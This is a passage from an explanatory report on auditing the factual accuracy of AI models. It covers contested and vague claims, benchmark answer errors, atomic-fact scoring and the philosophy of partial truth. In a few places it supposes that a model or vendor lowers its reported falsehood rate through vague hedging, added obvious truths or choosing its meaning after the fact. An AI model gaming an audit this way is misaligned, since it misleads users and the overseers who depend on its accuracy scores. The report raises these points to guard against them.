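Consulting consensus statements from professional bodies is easier than running a new survey, but the statements can hide a minority that accepted a compromise. Many also concern what to do rather than what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these two kinds of disagreement, and notes that a doctor must act even when colleagues agree that two treatments are equally promising. A guideline that recommends surgery therefore does not show that experts think surgery works better.

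The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, avoids some of this loss of information by rating evidence and agreement separately. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to set a level of confidence, from very low to very high. An auditor could interpret the four combinations of the lowest and highest ratings as follows.

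| | Limited evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Experts share a view that few studies have tested | Settled |
| Low agreement | Largely unknown | Contested |

A confidence level alone would not distinguish a question that has been little studied from one with many good studies and two camps of experts. Separate ratings for evidence and agreement can, but not perfectly, because conflicting results make the evidence less consistent and so can lower both ratings. IPCC authors also judge agreement from the literature, not from polls of scientists, so "low agreement" cannot be translated into a percentage of experts.

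### False balance

Journalists call it *false balance* when a report gives two sides equal standing although the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. Auditors make the same mistake if they label a settled claim "contested". Companies and campaigners have sometimes tried to make settled claims look contested. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that doubt was the company's product, because it was the best way to compete with the facts about smoking in the public's mind.

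Long lists of dissenting experts are one way to create doubt about a scientific consensus. An American petition against the consensus on global warming collected more than 31,000 signatures from people with science degrees, but by the organisers' own count, only 39 of them were climatologists. A large number of signatures is weak evidence of what experts in a field think if most signatories work outside it and nobody knows how many specialists declined to sign.

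AI companies also benefit when false claims are labelled "contested". If a model makes 10 false claims in 1,000 and the auditor moves five of them to "contested", the reported falsehood rate halves. To guard against this, before seeing any verdicts, the auditor can decide who counts as an expert and how large a dissenting minority must be for a claim to count as contested. The people who draw the sample should be independent of the company, and the published results should list every contested claim with the evidence that experts are divided.

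Strict rules against fringe views can also lead auditors to mark true claims false. In the early 1980s, most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Two Australian researchers suspected a bacterium, but few specialists took them seriously. The two were right and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. An audit in 1983 that followed majority opinion would have marked their claim false. No threshold prevents all such errors, so the auditor should date each verdict and revisit it when important new evidence appears.

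### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI models. Its creators intended it to contain no contested questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper, every question had to have an unambiguous answer that experts in the field accept.

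In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported a review of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its AI agent, Crow, searched the scientific literature for evidence on the official answers, and independent specialists also assessed them. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share as 29%. FutureHouse published a vetted subset of 149 questions.

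The exam's selection process helps explain the errors. Its creators accepted a question for human review only if leading models failed it, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that test. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed. If just 5% of the 70,000 had wrong official answers and the models never matched these, 3,500 of the 13,000 would have been wrong, or 27%. Human reviewers then had to catch the wrong answers, but according to Ríos they were told to spend no more than five minutes checking each explanation.

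An answer that contradicts the literature may be wrong, or the question may be unclear, so the contradiction alone does not make the answer contested. For example, one question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year. Chemists who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the question covers an artificial element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms.

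*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead reports disagreement between experts, at 15.4% for the exam as a whole and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those subjects rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the apparent conflict with FutureHouse's result could therefore come from how dissent is counted.

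Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba later corrected the exam in *HLE-Verified*. They had outside specialists check each question and its answer, compared the results with answers from several models, and let their own experts decide. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 after two teams independently proposed repairs, and left the remaining 689 as "uncertain". Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the corrections.

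The 689 uncertain questions make up 28% of the exam, but not all of them divide experts. Zhai and colleagues also used the label when a question needed unusual assumptions or knowledge that their team lacked. They attempted repairs only in mathematics and four scientific fields, and put questions from subjects with less objective standards in the uncertain group. In biology and medicine, the subjects at the centre of the original complaint, most doubts could be settled, and calling all the criticised answers "contested" would have hidden many clear errors. Of the questions there that failed the first check, 58.6% had a valid official answer, 38.2% had an invalid one, and about 3% remained uncertain.

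A review in physics found even more faults, but the reviewers looked for them only in questions the model had failed. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine the exam questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They traced 86 of 98 failures to faulty questions or official answers and removed those questions, which left 116 of 202. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The removal alone is enough to explain the whole rise, since 47.3% of 202 is about 96, and 96 out of 116 is 83%. An auditor who searches for contested claims only among those marked "false" will introduce the same bias, because every contested claim found lowers the falsehood rate.

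### Claims about what experts think

A model can avoid taking sides on a contested claim by attributing it. For example, "Most economists think that a $9 minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs" is a claim about what economists think, so an auditor can check it without knowing what the wage would do to employment. The 2013 panel is evidence that the claim was false at the time, since only about a third of the panel agreed that the wage would have this effect.

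A plain assertion and its attributed version ("Most experts think that...") can have different verdicts even when the science is settled. In 1940, "Most biologists think that human body cells have 48 chromosomes" was true, although the cells had 46. An auditor therefore cannot mark a model's plain assertion true just because an attributed version would be true. The reader saw the plain assertion and may not have realised that experts disagree.

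Attribution also makes false balance easier to catch. "Climate scientists are evenly divided on whether recent warming is mostly natural" is false. Vaguer attributions are harder to fault, because "some experts believe" is true if two of them do. A model that adds this phrase to every controversial statement could have a very low falsehood rate while telling users little about which view the evidence supports. If auditors report attributed claims separately, readers can see how much such phrasing lowers the rate.

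### Uncertainty in US procurement rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, models must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This covers both unknown claims, where information is incomplete, and contested ones, where it is contradictory.

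Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the principles. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. His memorandum of 11 December 2025 requires new contracts for language models to include the principles, and asks agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may ask vendors how a model responds when reliable information is contradictory or open to interpretation, and may request its test scores on both ambiguous and straightforward questions. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

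In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy still said that agencies must enforce the principles (DOE, 2026). The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

The memorandum sets no threshold for when information counts as contradictory and names no one to decide which sources are reliable. The legal publication Lawfare criticises it for leaving unclear how a model should determine factual accuracy, and argues that language models have no mechanism for doing so. That overstates the problem for current models, which can search the web and compare sources. But a search does not settle which sources are reliable, and a vendor and an agency that disagree about that could reach opposite conclusions about the same answer. If the threshold for contradictory information is too low, a model will have to present manufactured controversies as real ones, but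 if it is too high, the model can state one side of a real scientific dispute as fact and still comply.

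## Vague and underspecified claims

Raters can agree on every relevant fact about a vague claim and still give opposite verdicts, because the wording leaves open what would make the claim true. Experts who are divided over eggs and heart disease, by contrast, agree on what the claim means.

| Problem | Claim an AI model might make | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness: a word has no sharp boundary | "Most countries tax sugary drinks" | Whether 105 of 195 countries would count as "most" |
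| Ambiguity: the words have several distinct meanings | "The trial enrolled older men and women" | Whether the women were older too |
| Underspecification: a detail is missing | "The motorway speed limit is 120 km/h" | The country, since this is true of Spain and false of France |

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, separates vagueness from ambiguity with an invented word for numbers. If the only rules for "nice" are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not, the word is vague, because no rule covers 13, 14 or 15. If "nice" instead has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it is ambiguous, and 15 is nice only in the second sense.

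A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, this does not work for borderline cases. For example, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under 18 just by intending it.

Some claims look vague only because the rater does not know the accepted definition. The encyclopedia's example is the question of where a snake's tail begins. It sounds unanswerable, but a rater can find the tail by following the body down from the rib cage. An auditor should look for a standard definition before calling a claim vague.

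### Three accounts of borderline cases

Philosophers study borderline cases through the *sorites paradox*. If all 195 countries tax sugary drinks, then most do. If one country repeals its tax, that never seems to change whether "most" applies. But then countries could repeal their taxes one at a time, and we would conclude that most countries tax sugary drinks even when none do. Defining "most" as "more than half" would stop the argument at 98, but many speakers would hesitate to call 98 of 195 "most".

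Suppose that 105 countries, or 54%, have the tax. Three well-known accounts of vagueness recommend different labels for the claim that most countries do.

| Account | Status of the claim | Recommended label |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden sharp boundary | True or false, but nobody can know which | "Unknown", or a probability |
| Truth on every acceptable sharpening | Neither true nor false | "Borderline", with no true-or-false verdict |
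| Degrees of truth | True to some degree, such as 0.6 | A point on a graded scale |

Timothy Williamson argues that "most" has an exact but hidden cut-off, perhaps 107 countries, which depends on how all speakers use the word. The cut-off would have been different if people had used the word slightly differently. On his view, someone who believes that 105 is too few may therefore be right, but only by luck, which is not knowledge. This explains why recounting the countries does not help. If 20 borderline claims each have a 50% chance of being false, an auditor could still estimate that about 10 are false, although nobody can say which.

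The main objection is that loose habits of speech seem unable to fix such an exact number. Supporters reply that a word can have a boundary without speakers deciding on one. A survey chapter also called *Vagueness*, in the *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Language*, raises a further difficulty. Ignorance alone does not explain why people find a hidden cut-off for "bald" incredible, because they are comfortable with the idea that one lottery ticket will win even though they can never know in advance which one.

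In Fine's account, *supervaluationism*, the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise are called sharpenings. For "most", these might include "more than half", "at least 60%" and "at least two-thirds". A claim is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. With 105 countries, the claim is true on "more than half" but false on "at least 60%", so it is neither true nor false. It would be true with 150 countries and false with 60.

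Critics object that this account brings the sharp boundary back. Every sharpening sets an exact number of countries at which "most" begins, so on this account the statement "There is an exact number at which 'most' begins" is true, although no particular number is the right one. A more practical problem for auditors is that the line between acceptable and unacceptable sharpenings is also vague. If an auditor also accepts "at least 80%", 150 of 195 countries (77%) becomes a borderline case too.

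Degree theorists give each claim a value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). The value for "Most countries tax sugary drinks" rises gradually as more countries adopt the tax. In the usual version, two claims joined by "and" get the lower of their values, and two joined by "or" get the higher. An auditor could give the sugary drinks claim a value of 0.6 and count it as 0.4 of a falsehood.

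Fine's objection uses the example of a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. If "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" each have a value of 0.5, then "The blob is pink and red" also gets 0.5, even though it is plainly false because the two colours exclude each other. The objection matters less in an audit that splits compound statements before rating them. Mark Sainsbury's complaint that degree theory replaces one artificial line with infinitely many is harder to avoid. No fact about countries or about English seems to make the value 0.6 rather than 0.61.

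None of these accounts gives an auditor good grounds for labelling the claim simply "false". A separate "borderline" label is easier to defend, but it will not end the disagreement among raters, because it replaces the unclear boundary between "true" and "false" with two unclear boundaries, one on either side of "borderline".

### How wording divides raters in AmbiFC

*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) measured how much unclear wording divides people who check claims. Crowd workers wrote 10,722 claims based on yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Raters then judged whether passages from a Wikipedia page supported each claim, refuted it or did neither, which gave 51,369 pairs of a claim and a passage. Two people rated each pair, and at least three more rated it if either of the first two had found evidence for or against the claim.

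Raters could also signal doubt by marking a "supported" or "refuted" verdict as uncertain, or by marking a neutral passage as relevant. A single such mark put a pair in the uncertain group. Among pairs with five or more ratings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.553 in the certain group and 0.206 in the uncertain group. At least one rater chose "supported" and another "refuted" for 21.6% of the uncertain pairs and 11.3% of the certain ones.

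Raters' mistakes explain little of this disagreement. The researchers reviewed about 12,500 rating tasks and found departures from the guidelines in only 3.2%. Raters who reached different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. For the pairs where the researchers could make the comparison, agreement (alpha) on which sentences counted as evidence was 0.264 among all raters of a pair, but 0.565 among those who had reached the same verdict.

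A researcher trained in linguistics then examined 384 pairs to see what kind of inference each verdict required. The table gives the estimated fall in alpha when a pair had each feature, after controlling for text length and for negation and words such as "all" in the claim.

| Feature | Example claim | Fall in alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK" | 0.65 |
| Underspecification | "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" | 0.61 |
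| Likely but unstated conclusion | "It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth" | 0.56 |
| Something the passage takes for granted | "The Queen Anne's Revenge was a real ship" | 0.38 |
| Something the passage only hints at | "Red eared sliders can live in the ocean" | 0.30 |
| Unclear reference | "Steve Carell will appear on the office season 9" | 0.30 |

According to the passage about skunks, people in Britain may keep them without a licence. Five of seven raters thought this refuted the claim, one thought it supported it, and one chose neutral. According to the passage about wisdom teeth, most adults have four. Three raters inferred that six must be rare, while two thought the passage did not settle the matter.

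The statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in agreement, so other causes account for much of the disagreement. The line between vagueness and ambiguity is also uncertain. The claim about Gibraltar coins divides raters because "can" may refer to physical possibility or legal permission. Those are distinct meanings, so at least some of what the researchers counted as vagueness is ambiguity.

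Raters often don't notice that a claim can be read another way. Even in the certain group, agreement on vague and underspecified claims was lower than the average for the whole collection. An auditor who relies on raters to flag unclear wording will therefore miss many cases.

Glockner and colleagues also trained language models to predict how raters would split, using *soft labels*, which record the share of raters who chose each option. The researchers scored a prediction by adding the differences between the predicted and actual shares, halving the total and subtracting it from 1. If raters split 60–20–20 and the model predicts 50–30–20, the score is 0.9. Models trained on soft labels scored 0.826 on average, compared with about 0.76 for models trained to give a single verdict.

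Including uncertain pairs in the training data made a larger difference. A model trained only on the certain pairs scored 0.642 on the uncertain ones, while a model trained on both groups scored 0.751. Of the three labels, the models predicted the share for "refuted" most accurately, but this is probably because few raters chose it and the models usually gave it a low share. The predicted share was off by an average of 4 percentage points where no rater had chosen "refuted" and 19 points where at least one had.

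These results do not show how often AI models write ambiguous claims. The claims came from people's search questions, and raters saw only one passage at a time. A rater who also had a page on American law might have judged the skunk claim differently.

### One rater, several readings

When raters split over an ambiguous claim, it is tempting to conclude that they hold different opinions. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested whether this is so. They collected 1,645 pairs of sentences, of which about a third were ambiguous, and had nine crowd workers judge ambiguous pairs in three steps:

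1. Each worker chose one label for the pair: if the first sentence was true, was the second true, false or neither?
2. The worker saw the ambiguous sentence alone with three possible interpretations, and marked which of them it could have. Usually two were real, and the third was a distractor that the researchers had made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back.
3. The worker labelled the pair again with each interpretation in place of the ambiguous sentence.

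The workers' labels had a multi-rater kappa of only 0.12 in the first step, rising to 0.67 in the third. For example, given that "John and Anna are married", four workers judged "John and Anna are not a couple" false and five judged it neither true nor false. When the first sentence read "married to each other", all nine chose "false".

On average, 93.7% of the workers accepted every real interpretation in the second step. Much of the original disagreement therefore arose because each person had to pick one label for a sentence they could read in two ways. If an audit reported that 44% of raters judged the claim about John and Anna false, readers would think the raters disagreed about it, although nearly everyone accepts both readings.

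The 93.7% figure probably overstates how well people notice ambiguity on their own. The workers also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, although some of these were close paraphrases and may have been acceptable. And it is easier to recognise an interpretation than to think of one. Even raters who can choose several labels usually choose only one, so people seem to settle on one reading when they work alone and accept others once they see them.

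Professional fact-checkers can overlook ambiguity too. One politician said that Rhode Island was "almost dead last" in the time murderers must serve before they can apply for parole. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated this true, without mentioning that "dead last" could mean either the shortest time or the longest. Liu and colleagues tried to detect ambiguous claims automatically among 200 that PolitiFact had checked. Their method caught 88.8% of the claims that the fact-checkers had described as ambiguous. Only 12.4% of the claims it flagged had been described that way, but many of the others contained ambiguities that the fact-checkers had not mentioned. An auditor could use a tool like this to choose which claims to inspect, but not to decide verdicts.

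### Scientific claims written by AI models

Unclear wording is also common in AI models' writing about science. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, June 2026) reported a pilot study of 958 claims from two models, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar. Two raters with at least a bachelor's degree in the field judged whether each claim was worth checking scientifically and, if so, whether the reference material supported it. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29 on the first question and 0.30 on the second. Agreement about support was highest in the life sciences (0.57) and close to chance in the arts and humanities (0.06).

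The researchers looked at examples where raters disagreed about whether a claim was worth checking, and found three recurring causes:

- **Scope.** "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants" does not tell the reader what the coatings are superior to. This is underspecification.
- **Interpretation of a term.** One rater took "conflict" in a claim about climate migration to cover any social tension, while the other found the claim too vague to check.
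- **The boundary of science.** Raters disagreed about whether a claim that Cynosarges, an ancient gymnasium, contributed to athletics in Athens was scientific at all. That dispute is about which claims belong in the audit, not about what the sentence means.

Raters in a small study agreed that some claims were too vague to check, such as "Staff in hospitals are motivated to strive for excellence in patient care." The researchers acknowledge that their findings are first impressions. If an auditor drops vague claims, a model can avoid verdicts of "false" by writing vaguely.

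Better instructions reduce disagreement between raters but do not eliminate it. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied AI summaries of customer service calls for the software company Cresta. When they told raters to check each part of a claim separately, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.28 to 0.58. It reached 0.82 only after they removed the claims that remained ambiguous, such as one that a customer was frustrated when the customer had only expressed concern. This last increase reflects an easier set of claims rather than better judgment of the hard ones.

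### Rewriting a claim to state one reading

An auditor can rewrite an ambiguous claim to have only one reading instead of removing it. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, made this a task for people and language models. They took claims from AmbiFC, mostly those that had divided raters most, and asked crowd workers to rewrite each one so that its accompanying passage clearly supported it.

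One worker labelled a claim as supported, refuted, ambiguous or unsubstantiated, then revised it. The next worker received the revised version without further explanation and did the same, until someone labelled the claim as supported. If three revisions were not enough, the researchers recorded that the evidence did not settle the matter. About half of the claims needed only one edit. The result was a set of 1,501 rewritten claims, including these:

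| Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| "The king of Cambodia does have power" | "The king of Cambodia has no political power, but has had influence" |
| "You can get held back in 7th grade" | "You can get held back in 7th grade in certain countries" |
| "Eric Clapton did sing Knocking on Heaven's Door" | "Eric Clapton did sing a cover of Knocking on Heaven's Door" |

Several rounds were necessary partly because people stop reading too soon. In a practice question, workers had to correct the claim that gold is the highest award an album can receive. The passage named platinum, multi-platinum and the highest award, diamond, but 15% of the revisions gave platinum as the highest and another 6% gave multi-platinum.

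The researchers then trained a small language model on the rewritten claims. For each claim, the model generated several rewrites and picked the one most similar to the rest. Crowd workers judged 72% of its rewrites to be good, compared with 82% of those written by people. Unchanged originals scored 27%, because some claims were already clear. The test covered only 50 claims, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Typical errors included leaving an ambiguous claim as it was, adding details not in the passage, and wrongly adding or omitting a "not".

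### Whether the rewrite is still what the model said

A good rewrite must at least answer the same question as the original. One claim in the collection was that nobody died when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. The passage mentioned that a blizzard from the same weather system killed 145 people elsewhere. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos point out that a rewrite about the blizzard deaths would be accurate but would no longer address the bridge.

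A rewrite that stays on the question can still be unsuitable for an audit. The researchers wanted to explain ambiguity to readers, and they state that a rewrite is not meant to represent what the speaker intended. Their instructions favour whichever reading the evidence supports. If an auditor rated these rewrites instead of the original claims, almost every ambiguous claim would come out true. If 20 claims in a sample of 1,000 had one true and one false reading, this could lower the falsehood rate by up to two percentage points. But someone who read that the king of Cambodia has power, and concluded that he governs the country, was still misinformed.

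How far a rewrite departs from the original depends on what was unclear. The auditor clarifies an ambiguous claim by selecting a meaning the words already had, but clarifies an underspecified claim by adding a detail, which may be justified if it comes from the conversation. For example, if a user asked about driving in Spain, the auditor can add "in Spain" to the claim about the speed limit because any reader would have understood it that way. If the user mentioned no country, the auditor's choice of country would determine the verdict.

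Rewriting a vague claim changes it the most. Suppose a model says that most countries tax sugary drinks, and an auditor rewrites this as "105 of 195 countries tax sugary drinks." The new claim is precise and easy to check, but it gives the model credit for a figure it never provided. Someone who read "most" may have pictured 150 countries.

An auditor could ask the model which reading it meant, but the model would be answering after the fact and might choose the reading that makes it right. The auditor could instead call an ambiguous claim true only if every reasonable reading is true, which resembles a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis. Michael Tye objects that only the disambiguated versions of an ambiguous sentence are true or false. Auditors can accept this and still use the rule, since a claim that is true on every reading misinforms nobody.

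When a claim is true on one reading and false on another, the auditor could show the original answer to a group of ordinary readers, before anyone checks the evidence, and ask them what it means. If nine in ten chose the false reading, the verdict "false" would reflect how most users understood the answer. If they split evenly, no single rewrite would capture what they all understood, so the auditor should keep the original wording and publish a verdict for each reading.

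## Partly true and misleading claims

A claim with one clear meaning can still be only partly right. People call such claims "half true", but the phrase covers at least four different problems.

| Problem | Example | The facts | What depends on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compound with one false part | "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, studied in Paris, won two Nobel Prizes and died in 1944" | She died in 1934; the rest is true | Whether the date matters |
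| A near miss on a number | "The Eiffel Tower is 320 metres tall" | It is 330 metres tall, so the figure is 3% too low | How exact a figure the reader needs |
| A generalisation with exceptions | "Mammals give birth to live young" | The platypus and the echidnas lay eggs | Whether the reader takes it to mean all mammals or nearly all |
| An accurate statement that misleads by omission | "This pill halves the risk of a stroke" | The risk falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Whether the reader expects a large benefit |

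A rater can catch the errors about Curie and the Eiffel Tower by checking a reference book, although the auditor must still decide how close a number has to be to count as correct. The claim about mammals is false if it means all of them and true if it means nearly all, so the verdict depends on how readers understand it. The claim about the pill contains no error, but a reader who doesn't know the original risk may expect the pill to help many patients, when it prevents one stroke for every 1,000 people who take it.

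One label can cover several of these problems. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) quotes PolitiFact's definition of "Half True", which applies to statements that are partly accurate but omit something important or ignore the context.

### Splitting sentences into atomic claims

An audit that judges whole sentences counts the claim about Curie as one false claim out of one (100%), while an audit that judges the parts separately counts one false claim out of four (25%).

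Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built a measure on the parts. They call each part an *atomic fact*, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Sentences written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The researchers rejected a "partly supported" label because raters may disagree about what it means. They also rejected the strict rule that every part must have support, since it treats a mostly correct answer like a mostly wrong one. In their illustration, the source supports 66.7% of the facts in one answer and 10% in another, and the strict rule gives both a score of zero. Their own score for an answer is

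score = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

and a model's score is the average over the questions it answers.

Min and colleagues checked AI-written biographies of 183 people, one fact at a time. A language model split each biography into separate facts, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers checked the facts against Wikipedia. Where two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in a biography by the 2023 version of ChatGPT and 71.5% of those in one by PerplexityAI, which searches the web.

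More than half of the other 28.5% of PerplexityAI's facts were irrelevant to the question, and without them its score would have been about 85%. The researchers examined 30 of its unsupported facts and found that only 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven were facts that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, five were subjective, and three were raters' mistakes. An auditor who reports every unsupported fact as false will therefore overstate the falsehood rate.

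The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. An open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps all three. Contested and vague claims violate the assumption that support is beyond dispute. Equal weighting means a wrong dose of medicine lowers the score no more than a wrong birthplace does.

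FActScore tries to check every claim, so a comparison such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" can count against a model. *VERISCORE* (2024) skips such claims.

Some researchers split a sentence into parts but still apply the strict rule. In *CLATTER* (2025), a claim fails if the source does not support even one of its components, and DeepFact also rejected a whole sentence for one bad part. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) uses a measure that counts a whole answer as a failure if one claim in it lacks support. The same model can therefore have very different error rates depending on whether facts, sentences or answers are counted. If 1% of atomic facts are false and the errors fall at random, about 4% of sentences with four facts and 30% of answers with 35 facts contain an error.

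### What splitting misses

Splitting a statement into separate claims helps when it is compound, but not when it makes only one claim, as in "The Eiffel Tower is 320 metres tall" or "Mammals give birth to live young".

Even compound sentences have no natural point at which to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits into one claim for each state, but a splitter could list three more: that some state has such a ban, that California has banned something, and that there is a place called California. If New York had no ban, the sentence would be 50% false after the first split and 20% false with the three extra claims. When *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared splitting methods on one fixed set of biographies, the scores varied by method. An auditor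 who compares two models should therefore split both models' answers in the same way, although a model can still lower its falsehood rate by adding obvious truths.

Splitting can also change what the rater judges. *EvoTrustRAG* instructs a language model to leave out hedges when it lists an answer's claims. If the model turns "Coffee may protect the liver" into "Coffee protects the liver", the rater will judge a stronger claim than the original. *DnDScore* (2024) cites earlier work that found a trade-off between the accuracy splitting adds and the noise it introduces.

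Splitting a claim into separate facts can also lose the connection between them. *Beware of deception* (2023) uses the example of a PolitiFact fact-check of a television ad in which the Florida Democratic Party accused Governor Rick Scott of cutting education "to pay for" tax breaks for corporations. PolitiFact rated the claim half true and described the causal link between the two cuts as murkier than the ad suggested. A splitter that produces only "Scott cut education" and "Scott cut corporate taxes" removes this doubtful part. It would have to add a third claim, that the education cuts paid for the tax cuts.

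The order of sentences can suggest a cause that the text never states. Swapping the sentences in "The newspaper published the photographs. The minister resigned." changes the implied cause, although both claims stay the same. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test set of such texts, in which each claim is correct but the overall narrative is wrong.

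Splitting an answer into claims doesn't reveal omissions, because a missing fact never appears on the list. Some scores reward completeness. The version of VeriScore in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to the median for all the models tested. But this measures how many supported facts an answer contains, not which facts are missing. An answer that lists ten benefits of a drug could score well even if it leaves out the drug's one deadly side effect.

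*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, distinguishes semantics, the literal meaning of words, from pragmatics, what people infer from their use. Formal methods can do well on literal meaning, especially when it involves arithmetic. One tool for financial claims accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing methods accepted between 6 and 92. But a claim can pass every such test and still mislead, and splitting a sentence into smaller claims may lose what it implied even when the split preserves its truth.

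A rater needs information from outside the answer to notice an omission. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that compares a news article with related coverage, writes out the fact that seems to be missing, and uses it to judge the article. An auditor could similarly compare a model's answer with a good reference article on the same question.

### Partial truth as the truth of a part

Philosophers have tried to define what it means for a false statement to be partly true. In *Aboutness*, Yablo (2014) describes Zina complaining that he never took her out for ice cream any more. He had taken her the day before, on her birthday. Her complaint was false as a generalisation but true about ordinary days.

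Yablo defines a statement as partly true if it has a part that is wholly true. "Snow is white and expensive" is partly true because one part of it, "Snow is white", is wholly true.

The hard question is what counts as a part. It cannot be everything that a statement implies. "Cats lay eggs" implies "Cats lay eggs or Paris is in France", which is true, so every false statement would have a true part. Yablo's answer is that a part must not introduce a new subject. Plebani (2018), in *Partial Truth*, sets out a simple version of this idea. A *truthmaker* is a minimal set of facts that would make a statement true, and a *falsemaker* is a minimal set that would make it false. B is a part of A if

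1. A implies B,
2. some truthmaker of A implies each truthmaker of B, and
3. some falsemaker of A implies each falsemaker of B.

"Cats lay eggs or Paris is in France" fails condition 2. The location of Paris is enough to make it true, and no fact about cats implies where Paris is.

Plebani also describes a puzzle that any definition of partial truth has to solve. Three assumptions seem obvious:

- If one half of an "and" statement is true, the whole statement is partly true.
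- If two statements are logically equivalent, either both are partly true or neither is.
- Some statements are not even partly true.

Three principles about partial truth are inconsistent: some claims are not even partly true, a claim with a true half is partly true, and logically equivalent claims have the same status. Suppose "Cats lay eggs" is not even partly true. "Cats lay eggs, and either cats lay eggs or Paris is in France" has a true second half, so it should be partly true. But it is logically equivalent to "Cats lay eggs", which would then be partly true too. Yablo's theory avoids the contradiction by denying that a true half is always a part in the required sense. The philosopher Kit Fine instead denies that logically equivalent claims must have the same status, so on his account a change of wording alone can make a claim partly true.

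Yablo's definition supports splitting the claim about Curie, since three of its parts are wholly true, but the definition offers no way to decide how much each part should count. In Plebani's simple version, an atomic statement has no part except itself, so "The Eiffel Tower is 320 metres tall" gets no credit for being close. A speaker at the Collège de France raised a related objection, that some statements seem half true as a whole rather than wholly true in one part. Similarly, a wall can be partly blue because one corner is bright blue or because all of it is a bluish grey.

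### Closeness to the truth

"The solar system has nine planets" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "The solar system has nine billion planets". Philosophers call this closeness *truthlikeness*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Karl Popper was the first to try to define it. He called the truths that follow from a theory its truth content, and the falsehoods its falsity content. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has more truth content and no more falsity content, or less falsity content and no less truth content. A has more truth content than B if it implies every truth that B implies and at least one other, and falsity content is compared in the same way.

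In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition of truthlikeness can never rank one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof. Let A and B both be false, and let f be any falsehood that A implies.

1. Suppose A implies a truth t that B does not. Then A also implies "t and f", which is false. B does not imply "t and f", because it would then imply t. So A has an extra falsehood as well as an extra truth.
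2. Suppose B implies a falsehood g that A does not. The statement "not f, or g" is true, because f is false. B implies it, because B implies g. A does not, because A implies f, and the two together would give g. So A avoids a falsehood but also misses a truth.

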